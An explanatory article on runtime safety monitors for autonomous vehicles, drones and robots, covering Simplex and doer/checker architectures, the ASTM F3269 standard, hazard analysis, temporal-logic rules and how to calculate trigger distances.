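# Runtime safety monitors for autonomous systems, and why the monitor is itself safety-critical

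## What is a runtime monitor, and why do autonomous systems need one?

A runtime monitor is a device or program that checks an autonomous system during operation. It compares what the system is doing, or is about to do, with limits engineers set beforehand. If the system is about to cross a limit, the monitor blocks the action or passes control to a simpler system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, list uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft, robot arms and aircraft.

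The technique has many names, including run-time assurance, safety filtering and doer/checker design. In nearly all versions, a controller decides what the system does, and a monitor checks only whether the result stays within the limits. The monitor works the same way whether the controller is a neural network, a bought-in autopilot or a human pilot.

Engineers use monitors mainly in safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure could kill people, damage property or harm the environment. A monitor that engineers rely on to prevent such harm is safety-critical too.

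### What testing and proof leave open

Engineers normally establish that a system is safe before it enters service. In commercial aviation, regulators want evidence about any dangerous failure more likely than roughly one in a billion flight hours. Engineers could not observe events that rare in a test programme of practical length, so they have to get the evidence largely by analysing the design. This works when somebody can read the design and trace each piece of it back to a requirement. Hobbs and colleagues observe that neural-network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees of this kind.

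Such controllers are also hard to test. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that a robot's behaviour can be so sensitive to its starting conditions that it is practically impossible to repeat a test exactly. Testers may spend much of their effort getting the robot to show the behaviour they want to examine. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey the field in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and conclude that testing and simulation alone cannot give enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. They turn instead to formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

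But a proof depends on its assumptions. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the typical result as a theorem: given assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system S satisfies the requirement R. If an assumption turns out to be false in service, the theorem remains true but no longer guarantees that S satisfies R. Rushby's example is a Boeing 777 flying near Perth in August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

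Earlier that year, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel still on board. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. The requirements were wrong, so checking the software against its low-level requirements would not have found the fault. Both aircraft carried certified software. Rushby expects most software failures in such systems to come from violated assumptions, some of which were oversights and some of which were true at certification but became false when the surroundings changed.

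This problem is worse for a vehicle on a public street than for an airliner, because the vehicle's designers have to make assumptions about roadworks, weather, children and other drivers, and nobody can list them all.

Checking safety during operation is a smaller problem than proving a controller safe, because a monitor only has to assess the situation the system is actually in, while a proof has to hold for every situation it might meet. The monitor and its fallback can also be much simpler than the controller, because they do not have to deliver parcels quickly or fly efficiently. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the work of verifying the monitor does not grow as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change the controller. This is especially useful when the controller is a neural network that its developers retrain every few weeks.

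Runtime monitoring still requires work before deployment. Engineers must verify the monitor with the same tests and proofs that fell short for the controller, in the hope that they suffice for a simpler component. The monitor also relies on assumptions about its sensors and how the vehicle responds to the brakes. Rushby does not propose monitoring as a replacement for traditional certification, and Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to already have some confidence in the controller.

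### A delivery vehicle and the basic vocabulary

A small electric vehicle that carries parcels through a town might be controlled by a neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. Its developers trained the network on recordings of human driving. The vehicle usually slows down for a pram, but no written rule makes it do so. It must not come too close to an obstacle, so the developers added a monitor with its own distance sensor to enforce this.

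The minimum distance is a *behavioural limit*, a condition on the vehicle's behaviour that a machine can check. The monitor acts earlier, at a *trigger threshold* set inside the limit, because a moving vehicle needs time and room to stop. When the measured distance reaches the threshold, the monitor cuts off the network's speed command. This is an example of *inhibition*, which means preventing an unsafe action from taking effect by blocking or altering a command.

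Cutting off the command does not by itself stop the vehicle, so a *recovery function*, in this example a simple braking routine, has to take over. It brings the vehicle to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Standing still is a safe state on a wide pavement but not on a level crossing. An aeroplane in flight cannot stand still, so its recovery function might return it to level flight.

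Suppose low sun blinds the camera and the network keeps the car moving towards a parked van at the same speed. This is a *demand*, a situation in which the controller will cause harm unless the monitor intervenes. *Coverage* is the share of demands in which the monitor both detects the danger and prevents the harm. A monitor that detects the van but brakes too late has not covered that demand.

The opposite error is a *false intervention*, as when the vehicle brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag. Such a stop can endanger a cyclist following close behind. When designers make the monitor more sensitive to raise its coverage, they often increase false interventions too.

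A *fault* is a defect in some part of the system, and a *failure* is the event in which a part stops doing what it should. A loose connector on the distance sensor is a fault that can exist for weeks before causing a failure. The failure occurs when the connection drops and the monitor no longer receives the distance. Similarly, the flawed assumption in the Boeing 777's restart procedure was present before the flight near Perth on which it mattered.

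### Logging, alerting and intervening

Some systems that engineers call monitors cannot stop an unsafe action. Rushby describes responses that range from recording an anomaly and waiting for clearer signs of trouble to starting a recovery at once. Records can show developers which situations they tested badly, but they don't protect a person in front of a vehicle. An alert helps only if somebody receives it and can act on it.

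Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident from May 2016. A student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. The warnings were correct, but the pilot could not hear them. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had installed the system less than two years earlier.

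A driverless delivery vehicle is always in the same position as that aircraft. A remote operator might answer an alert, but only if the connection holds and there is time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat the power to alter unsafe commands as the critical feature of run-time assurance. A faulty logger corrupts the records without affecting the vehicle's motion, but a monitor that can apply the brakes can also apply them at the wrong moment.

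### From Simplex to doer and checker

An early version of the idea was computer security's "reference monitor", which checks critical security properties while a system runs and which Rushby traces to 1972. For control systems, the usual starting point is the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents a method for installing new control software in a plant without shutting it down, and demonstrates the method on a semiconductor manufacturing process. If the new software misbehaved, the system could fall back on software the operators already trusted.

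Lui Sha, one of the designers of Simplex, gave the principle its best-known name in a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. The programmer has a slow sorting routine that has been formally verified and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast routine runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order of the result in a single pass. If the order is wrong, or a timer shows that the fast routine is late, the slow routine sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct and usually comes quickly.

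The trick works because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it. Driving and flying offer no such check, because nobody can look at a single steering command and certify it as correct. In Sha's solution, Simplex, the monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command is carried out. The monitor rejects the command if that is in doubt and otherwise lets it through, so Simplex protects against disaster but allows mediocre driving.

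Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

Engineers working on road vehicles developed a similar arrangement called doer/checker. Koopman (2018) describes the "doer" as the part that provides normal, untrusted functionality and the "checker" as conventional software that is solely responsible for safety. Koopman and Wagner had already argued that, when the doer is learned software, its failure makes the vehicle drive badly but is dangerous only if the checker fails too.

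This claim holds only if the doer has no way around the checker. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest testing this with a thought experiment in which the doer knows every detail of the design and tries to cause the worst harm it can. If the doer could succeed, it is relevant to safety, and its developers must build it to a correspondingly high standard. The delivery vehicle would fail this test if, say, the neural network could send a message that switched off the distance check.

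*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the pattern as a common architecture for learned controllers, used mostly to prevent collisions and keep vehicles on the road. Meeting those goals doesn't ensure that a vehicle can still complete its trip.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a robot similar to the imagined delivery vehicle. The robot is meant to carry parcels along pavements and must stay within one metre of its planned path. The monitor predicts where the next command would take the robot, and allows the command only if a simpler path-following controller could still bring the robot back without breaking that limit. The team had verified this controller's ability to recover on a mathematical model.

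In simulations that used the same model, predicting one control step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. When the team injected faults on the real robot, the same setting let it stray more than five metres from its path in every configuration. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. Predicting fifteen steps ahead kept the robot within 0.7 metres of its path.

The team then put a neural network in control on an urban course, with the monitor predicting twelve steps ahead. Over three runs, the robot stayed within about 0.4 metres of its path, with about one brief intervention per run. Three runs is a small sample. The team also found the extra margin by experiment, so the formal guarantee covers the model but not fully the physical robot.

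### The parts of ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM turned the pattern into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard offers manufacturers of unmanned aircraft an alternative to "design-time assurance", the traditional method of establishing the safety of each component before flight. It calls the controller the "complex function". In the first edition, this meant software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, defines it as any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance, so an ordinary car component can count as one.

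Around the complex function ASTM places four parts, which developers must build to an assurance level that matches the harm at stake.

| Part | Job | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Accepts trusted and untrusted data, validates the data and checks that independent measurements agree, then passes on only what the other parts may rely on | Checks that the distance to a parked van shrinks at the rate the wheel speed implies |
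| Safety monitor | Continuously evaluates the behaviour of the controller, of the whole system or of both, and selects which function should have control | Compares the distance with the trigger threshold and selects braking |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output, from the source that the monitor selected | Replaces the network's speed command with the braking command |
| Recovery function | Generates outputs intended to keep the system in a safe state | Brakes to a standstill |

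A person can fill some of these roles. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describes a learning autopilot backed up first by an automatic recovery function and then by a pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. Another example is an uncrewed cargo aircraft whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, which keeps it from flying over a populated one. Unlike ending the flight, some recoveries are temporary, and the controller gets its authority back afterwards.

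In ASTM's usage, "coverage" means the range of operating conditions for which both a suitable monitor and a suitable recovery function exist. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers go through the conditions in which they want the controller to operate, and wherever either the monitor or the recovery function is missing, they must develop it or rule out operation there. For example, if the delivery vehicle's distance sensor does not work in fog, the vehicle stays in the depot on foggy days. A system with complete coverage in this sense can still miss some of the demands that arise within its permitted conditions, so the share of demands averted needs separate attention.

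In the 2017 edition, ASTM also asked manufacturers to minimize nuisance triggers (false interventions), because they reduce efficiency and undermine users' confidence. It added that repeated recoveries during a single mission may indicate that the controller is not performing properly. On that view, the monitor is a backup, and a controller that frequently triggers it needs improvement.

The 2021 edition is stricter about the limits, which ASTM calls "predefined bounds". Any violation of a bound counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, which includes the controller and the four parts around it. If the delivery vehicle hits the van, the vehicle's makers cannot blame an unpredictable neural network, because they built the rest of the system expecting the network to be wrong sometimes.

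## How are behavioural limits chosen and written so that a machine can check them?

ASTM counts any violation of a predefined bound as a failure, so the designers' choice of bounds determines what counts as one. Each bound must be a condition on things the monitor can measure, with numbers and deadlines. An instruction such as "Be careful near people" is useful to a human driver but too vague for a monitor to check. Designers usually derive these conditions from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations that could lead to harm.

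### From a hazard to a rule

One common method is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and list the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which parts control which. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it would be hazardous to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. A command (or a missing command) that creates a hazard in a particular context is an *unsafe control action*. The analysts turn each one into a *safety constraint*, which states what the system must do instead.

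*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies this to automatic emergency braking in a simulated car. The braking controller slows the car when something is too close and sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle. If the braking controller brakes without updating the signal, the speed controller keeps accelerating against the brakes. The table shows the steps from hazard to rule for this case and for the delivery vehicle.

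| Step | Emergency braking | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car is too close to the object ahead | The vehicle is too close to an obstacle |
| Unsafe control action | The controller brakes but does not update its status signal | The neural network commands full speed near an obstacle |
| Safety constraint | The status signal must change when braking begins | The vehicle must slow down near obstacles and keep a minimum distance |
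| Observable signals | Deceleration, status signal | Distance from the monitor's own sensor, wheel speed |
| Monitor rule | If deceleration exceeds a set value, the status must not be zero | If the distance is below 3 metres, the speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within 1 second; the distance must always exceed 1 metre |

The same unsafe situation can have several causes. The throttle might stay open because the speed controller's program is wrong, because the message reaches the controller late, or because the braking controller never updated the status. Gautham and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each cause and placed a monitor where that cause would arise. When they corrupted the status signal in the simulation, the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres within four seconds, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres.

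The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network worked as designed but detected nothing, because the speed controller responded correctly to the signal it received and the message arrived on time. This result comes from one injected fault in a simplified model, so it does not show how often such a gap would matter on the road.

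### Which hazards a monitor can handle

Many hazards never become monitor rules. In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, Masson (2019) analysed a robot that drives along airport runways at night to measure the brightness of the lights. She used a method that Guiochet (2016) describes in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*. Analysts draw diagrams of the robot's tasks and apply guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than" to each step. For example, applying "other than" to the map-loading step raises the possibility that the operator loads the wrong map, which could send the robot through a prohibited zone.

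The analysis generated 1,623 possible deviations, of which 97 had harmful effects. Masson condensed these into ten hazards, and the monitor could address only four. Operating rules had to address five others. For instance, the control tower must confirm that no aircraft will use the runway. The robot's mechanical design had to address the last, debris falling onto the runway.

A rule can look quite different from the hazard behind it. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, a robot on the runway must be removed. The robot was originally meant to drive itself away, but relying on that would have meant certifying its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Masson proposed that the operator fetch it instead, which requires knowing where it is. The robot regularly reports its position, and the design treats those reports as reliable, so the remaining danger is a lost connection. The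 rule therefore became that the robot must not move while communication is down. A monitor can check this with a clock and a speed measurement, but the rule doesn't ensure that the operator is close enough to reach the robot in time.

Masson's work extends the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), which Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) presented in *SMOF* as a complete method for generating safety rules. In SMOF, each limit is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at all times. States that break it are catastrophic, states from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in one step are warning states, and all others are safe. A program searches for interventions in the warning states that prevent the system from reaching any catastrophic state. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) describe a factory robot whose arm must be folded whenever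 its platform moves faster than a set speed. The monitor can brake the platform or lock the arm, but locking the arm only helps while it is still folded.

Designers can define warning states only if they can leave a margin inside the limit. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out when such a margin is possible and proposes an alternative for when it is not, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

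A monitor that never released the brakes would satisfy most safety invariants, so SMOF also requires *permissiveness*. Strict permissiveness requires that the robot be able to reach every non-catastrophic state from every other one. The rule keeping the airport robot out of prohibited zones did not meet this requirement, because the monitor could only intervene with a full stop, and a robot stopped near a zone could not drive away. Masson had to use a weaker form of permissiveness, in which a person has to move the robot and restart it.

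Rules that make sense individually can conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic it cannot obey both, so SMOF's last step before implementation is to check the rules together for conflicts.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The delivery vehicle's rule contains the words "always" and "within 1 second", which ordinary logic has no symbols for. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds them. A *signal* is a quantity that varies over time, such as the distance d or the speed v. The simplest STL formulas compare a signal with a number, as in d > 1, and "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine them into longer ones. Two further symbols deal with time. **G** ("globally") means that a formula holds at every moment from now on, and **F** ("finally") means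 that it holds at some moment from now on. Either symbol can carry a time window, so **F**[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the rule is:

**G**(d > 1) and **G**(if d < 3 then **F**[0,1](v < 0.5))

In the following imaginary run, the vehicle approaches a parked van and brakes.

| Time (s) | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | d − 1 | Score of the slowing rule |
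|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.60 | 2.0 | 3.60 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.40 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The vehicle obeys the rule. It never comes within 1 metre of the van. It is within 3 metres at 1.0 seconds, but its speed is down to 0.4 by 2.0 seconds.

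The *robustness value* of a formula is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and its size shows how far the run is from the boundary. For example, the value of d > 1 is d − 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. **G** (always) takes the smallest value over time, and **F** (eventually) takes the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of the values of "not A" and B.

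The distance part of the rule therefore scores 0.4, the smallest value of d − 1. The slowing part has its lowest score, 0.1, at 1.0 seconds. The vehicle is then 0.4 metres inside the 3-metre line, so "not A" scores −0.4. Its lowest speed over the next second is 0.4, so B scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The slowing part takes the larger of these two scores. The whole rule takes the smaller of 0.4 and 0.1, so it scores 0.1.

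If the brakes respond half a second later, the vehicle is still moving at 1 metre per second at the deadline and stops only 0.4 metres from the van. The slowing part then scores −0.4, the distance part scores −0.6, and the whole rule also scores −0.6. Developers can use these scores to search simulations for the runs that come closest to a violation, which a true-or-false result would not identify. But the score mixes metres with metres per second, so somebody has to decide how the two units compare. Readings taken every half second can also miss a brief violation between them.

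The numbers in a rule also need justification. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu studied a neural network that uses cameras to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. They ran it in a flight simulator from many starting positions and recorded how far the aircraft strayed. Almost every run broke a limit of 30 feet, and about half broke a limit of 40. Every run stayed within a very wide limit, but a limit that wide could let the aircraft roll off the runway. Runs that started left of the centre line did much better than those that started on the right, which might be due to a problem with the training data, the cameras or the steering controller. Designers can use a study like this to find out how often a limit will be broken, but how far the aircraft can safely stray depends on the runway.

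### What a finite run can show

A monitor can check a rule only against what has happened so far. Suppose a delivery vehicle must never enter a tram lane. If it enters one, it has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. But an hour of driving without entering one does not prove that it never will. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite period of operation.

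A monitor can confirm the rule "the vehicle eventually arrives" once the vehicle arrives, but it can never declare the rule broken, because a vehicle that has been stuck behind a lorry for three hours might still arrive in the fourth. A rule that no finite run can refute is called a *liveness property*. Some rules can be neither confirmed nor refuted by a finite run. Suppose a vehicle operates indefinitely and must eventually recharge whenever its battery runs low. A monitor can never declare this rule satisfied, because the battery will run low again, or broken, because the vehicle might still recharge.

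Adding a deadline solves this problem. "The vehicle arrives within 40 minutes" has failed if the vehicle hasn't arrived when the 40 minutes are up. This approach is called bounded liveness. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) used it for research drones at the German Aerospace Center, giving a drone that had begun landing 20 seconds to reach the ground.

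Even with a deadline, a verdict can come too late to be useful. A monitor can confirm that the delivery vehicle has broken the slowing rule only after the full second has passed, so a monitor that has to prevent the violation needs a threshold that triggers sooner. Adolf and colleagues wrote their rules in Lola, a language in which a rule can refer to future readings and the monitor delays its verdict until they arrive. Rules that look ahead without limit may need ever more memory. The team found that it did not need such rules in flight, so it could fix the monitor's memory use in advance.

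### Limits on outcomes, commands and assumptions

The minimum distance limits an outcome, so it applies whatever causes the danger, whether a badly trained network or a stuck throttle. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) uses such a limit for an automated parcel-delivery vehicle. The monitor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, based on the path it would need for braking, and uses laser scanners to check the zone for obstacles.

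A monitor can only apply an outcome limit to what its sensors detect. Masson describes a security robot that drove into a toddler at a Silicon Valley shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen to the ground and the robot did not detect him. A minimum-distance rule would not have helped unless the monitor had a sensor that could detect him.

A limit on commands can take effect before the system acts on them. One example, from He and colleagues, is a limit on the steering angle that the aircraft's controller may command. Such a check is simple because it ignores the surroundings, but these often determine whether a command is safe. Gautham and colleagues note that braking at a given moment may prevent a collision in ordinary conditions but come too late on snow. The pavement robot built by Jäger and colleagues combines the two approaches, since its monitor predicts the outcome of each command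 before allowing it.

Designers can also monitor the assumptions behind their earlier tests and proofs. These often concern the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, weather and light. Aniculaesei and colleagues' vehicle may drive only while its camera images are valid, so the monitor measures the sharpness of each image and rejects any below a threshold. When an image is blurred, there is no longer good reason to trust the camera-based software, even if no collision is coming. The check covers only sharpness, so a sharp image of a completely unfamiliar scene would pass.

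In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues examine the assumptions behind a proof that an underwater vehicle can follow a pipeline without hitting anything. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as its model predicts and that its software makes only small errors when measuring distances from sonar images. A strong current or murky water could make these assumptions false.

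The vehicle may be in no danger even when an assumption fails. For instance, an error in measuring the distance to obstacles does not matter while the vehicle is not using that measurement. If the monitor stopped the vehicle whenever any assumption failed, it would often intervene unnecessarily. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining the estimates according to which assumptions currently matter. They had not yet built the complete system when they proposed this.

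Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, decide which assumptions to monitor by starting from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They ask what could undermine each of its claims in service, and from each answer they derive something to monitor, a criterion and a trigger. In their self-driving car example, the claims about detecting objects rest on tests of a particular software version, so one trigger is the car running an unapproved version. Another is a camera going more than six months without calibration.

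A third trigger is a fleet-wide rate of missed pedestrians more than 10 per cent above the rate in testing. This trigger leads to an investigation rather than an emergency stop because the test results comfortably exceeded the safety requirement. If the investigation confirms a problem, the operator might lower the speed limit or ground the fleet. The count includes only missed pedestrians that somebody or something else noticed, so the true rate may be higher. The method gives a documented reason for each monitor and exposes claims that have no monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated it with a simplified example and had not yet evaluated it in operation.

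### Geofencing a drone

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone must not cross. It may enclose the area where the drone is allowed to fly or a place it must avoid, such as an airport. Let s be the drone's distance from the boundary, positive on the permitted side and negative on the other, and let h be its height in metres. A geofence with a ceiling of 120 metres is then written as **G**(s > 0 and h < 120). Its robustness value shows how close the drone came to crossing the boundary or the ceiling.

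The geofence limits the consequences of failures that nobody has ruled out. A drone that loses power over an empty field is much less likely to hurt anyone than one that loses power over a crowded square. Adolf and colleagues note that European aviation authorities were developing rules under which approval would depend on both the aircraft and the specific operation, including limits on altitude, speed and location. But the geofence protects people only if they stay out of the area it encloses. If a festival opens in the field, the drone can stay inside its geofence and still fly over a crowd.

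A geofence also depends on accurate position data. Adolf and colleagues' monitor compares the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance the drone should have covered at its measured speed. If the satellite distance exceeds the expected distance by more than 1 metre, the monitor reports an invalid signal. This catches sudden jumps but not slow drift. The readings arrive 50 times a second, so an error that grew by 1 centimetre per reading would put the position off by 30 metres after a minute without triggering the check.

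### A working monitor with the wrong limit

The airport robot calculates its distance to prohibited zones from its own position and a stored map. If the operator loads the wrong map, the monitor may measure the distance to the wrong place and let the robot drive into a real prohibited zone, although no part of the monitor has failed. Masson therefore recommends marking the zones physically, so that the robot can detect them even when its map is wrong.

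Limits can also depend on assumptions about how other people behave. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that several well-known frameworks for safe driving, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, assume that other road users behave reasonably. A car can keep the distance such a framework prescribes and still be hit by a driver who runs a red light.

Engineers also make mistakes when they turn a sensible requirement into a formula, and three of the papers above appear to contain examples. He and colleagues intend an alarm when an aircraft's heading error stays large for more than ten seconds. Their printed formula requires the error to be above 10 degrees *until*, within nine seconds, it is 8 degrees or less. The formula fails as soon as the error is 9 degrees, which meets neither condition, and an error that shrinks gradually from 11 degrees to 7 must pass through 9. The rule "If the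 error exceeds 10 degrees, it must be 8 or less within nine seconds" would avoid this.

As printed, Adolf and colleagues' landing rule can never report a slow landing. It sets the elapsed time to zero whenever the drone is in its landing state, but reports an error only if the elapsed time exceeds the limit in that same state. Ruchkin and colleagues' formula also contains an error. They explain that missed obstacles matter when the sonar software reports no obstacle, and false detections matter when it reports one, but their formula reverses the two. A monitor built from it would not account for a missed obstacle when the software reported that the way was clear.

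These may be misprints that never reached any software. But specialists wrote all three rules, and a computer would have run them without reporting an error.

Designers can look for such gaps in several ways. Adolf and colleagues wrote their rules with the engineers responsible for each component and ran them on recordings of earlier flights. Recordings can expose false alarms, but they would reveal a landing rule that never triggers only if one of them contained a slow landing. Gautham and colleagues injected faults to create the dangerous situations, and their method includes a step where designers use the results to refine the safety constraints.

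*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes measuring how many of the listed hazards, unsafe control actions and transitions between states an assessment has covered. This helps analysts find items they listed but then neglected, but a hazard that nobody listed does not lower the score. Designers need information from the system's operation to find unlisted hazards. The original design behind Aniculaesei and colleagues' vehicle included a second monitor to check whether the current situation resembled those covered in testing and record unfamiliar situations for the developers. The team did not implement this monitor in the delivery project.

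## How does detection stop an unsafe action in time?

Even with a correct limit, a monitor helps only if it intervenes while the recovery function can still prevent the violation. The time available depends on how fast the system is moving and how well it can recover, and the monitor uses some of that time.

### One cycle of the monitor

Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a parked van that its neural network has not detected. The monitor repeats the same cycle many times a second. The table shows the cycle that leads to an intervention, with invented times for each step.

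| Step | What happens | Time (s) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | The sensor measures the distance to the van | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Estimate | The monitor filters the readings and calculates distance and speed | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Evaluate the rule | The monitor compares the distance with the trigger threshold | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Decide | The monitor selects braking | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Switch | The switch replaces the network's speed command with the braking command | 0.03 | 0.3 |
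| Recover | The brakes build up to full force | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The total delay is 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 3 metres. Half of the delay comes from the brakes, so a faster computer would not remove that half.

Published reaction times often cover only part of this cycle. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) reports 40 to 65 milliseconds for a monitor in a driving simulator. This is the time from the detection of the traffic light to the start of the vehicle's response, so it excludes how long the monitor takes to detect the light and how long the brakes take to work.

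### Calculating the trigger distance

The monitor has to trigger far enough from the van to allow for the delay, the braking and any error in the distance reading. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²) and the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the calculation is:

trigger distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + sensor error

= 10 × 0.3 + 10² / (2 × 5) + 0.5 = 3 + 10 + 0.5 = 13.5 metres

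In the worst case, this stops the vehicle just short of the van. To keep the 1-metre minimum distance set by the earlier rule, the monitor would have to trigger at 14.5 metres. If it waited until the measured distance was 10 metres, the vehicle could hit the van at nearly 6 metres per second.

The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 metres per second the trigger distance is 46.5 metres. At the original speed, on a wet road that halves the deceleration, it is 23.5 metres. The threshold is also reliable only if the delay it assumes is accurate. If a fault slowed the monitor's cycle to 0.5 seconds, the vehicle would need 15.5 metres, but the monitor would still trigger at 13.5. The F-16's ground-collision system solves a similar problem, with height in place of distance and a pull-up in place of braking.

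The calculation assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but the network might be accelerating it. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, models a car that may accelerate only if it could keep doing so until its next decision and still brake in time. If the delivery vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s², this rule raises the trigger distance to 14.8 metres. The model also includes a disturbance, such as a slope, that can add to the acceleration and weaken the braking. Allowing for a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² raises the distance to 18.5 metres. Fulton and Platzer argue that designers cannot ignore even a disturbance with a probability of only 5 per cent, since it might still happen at some point on a long drive.

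The disturbance could also be larger than the designers assumed. Fulton and Platzer therefore use two checks, which a program derives from the proved model. The first tests whether the model permits the command, and the second tests whether the car's actual motion matches the model's equations. On unexpected ice, the second check would fail, though perhaps only after the car had started to brake.

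Once the motion no longer matches the model, the monitor has no proof that any command is safe. In Fulton and Platzer's method, the learning system may then choose any action. A refined version rewards the system for returning to conditions that the model describes correctly, but Fulton and Platzer present this as a best effort, without the original safety guarantee.

### When the sensor range limits the speed

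Reversing the same calculation gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within the distance at which its monitor can detect an obstacle. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) does this for a car with a laser scanner and a verified obstacle-detection algorithm. The scanner has a range of 100 metres, but the algorithm guarantees detection of an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a saloon car, only within about 21 metres. With braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 10 milliseconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, the highest safe speed is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

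Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator by injecting faults into the car's perception as it drove towards a stationary vehicle. When the car was travelling below the calculated speed, the outcomes matched those of a car that began emergency braking at the start of the run.

However, their own timing measurements do not support the assumed delay of 10 milliseconds. In the worst case, the monitor took 38 milliseconds to detect obstacles and nearly 10 more to process the fault. At the calculated speed, the car covers about 0.7 metres in the additional time, far more than the 0.1-metre margin. Using the measured times would lower the safe speed only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second, but a designer who wants a guarantee must use the worst case.

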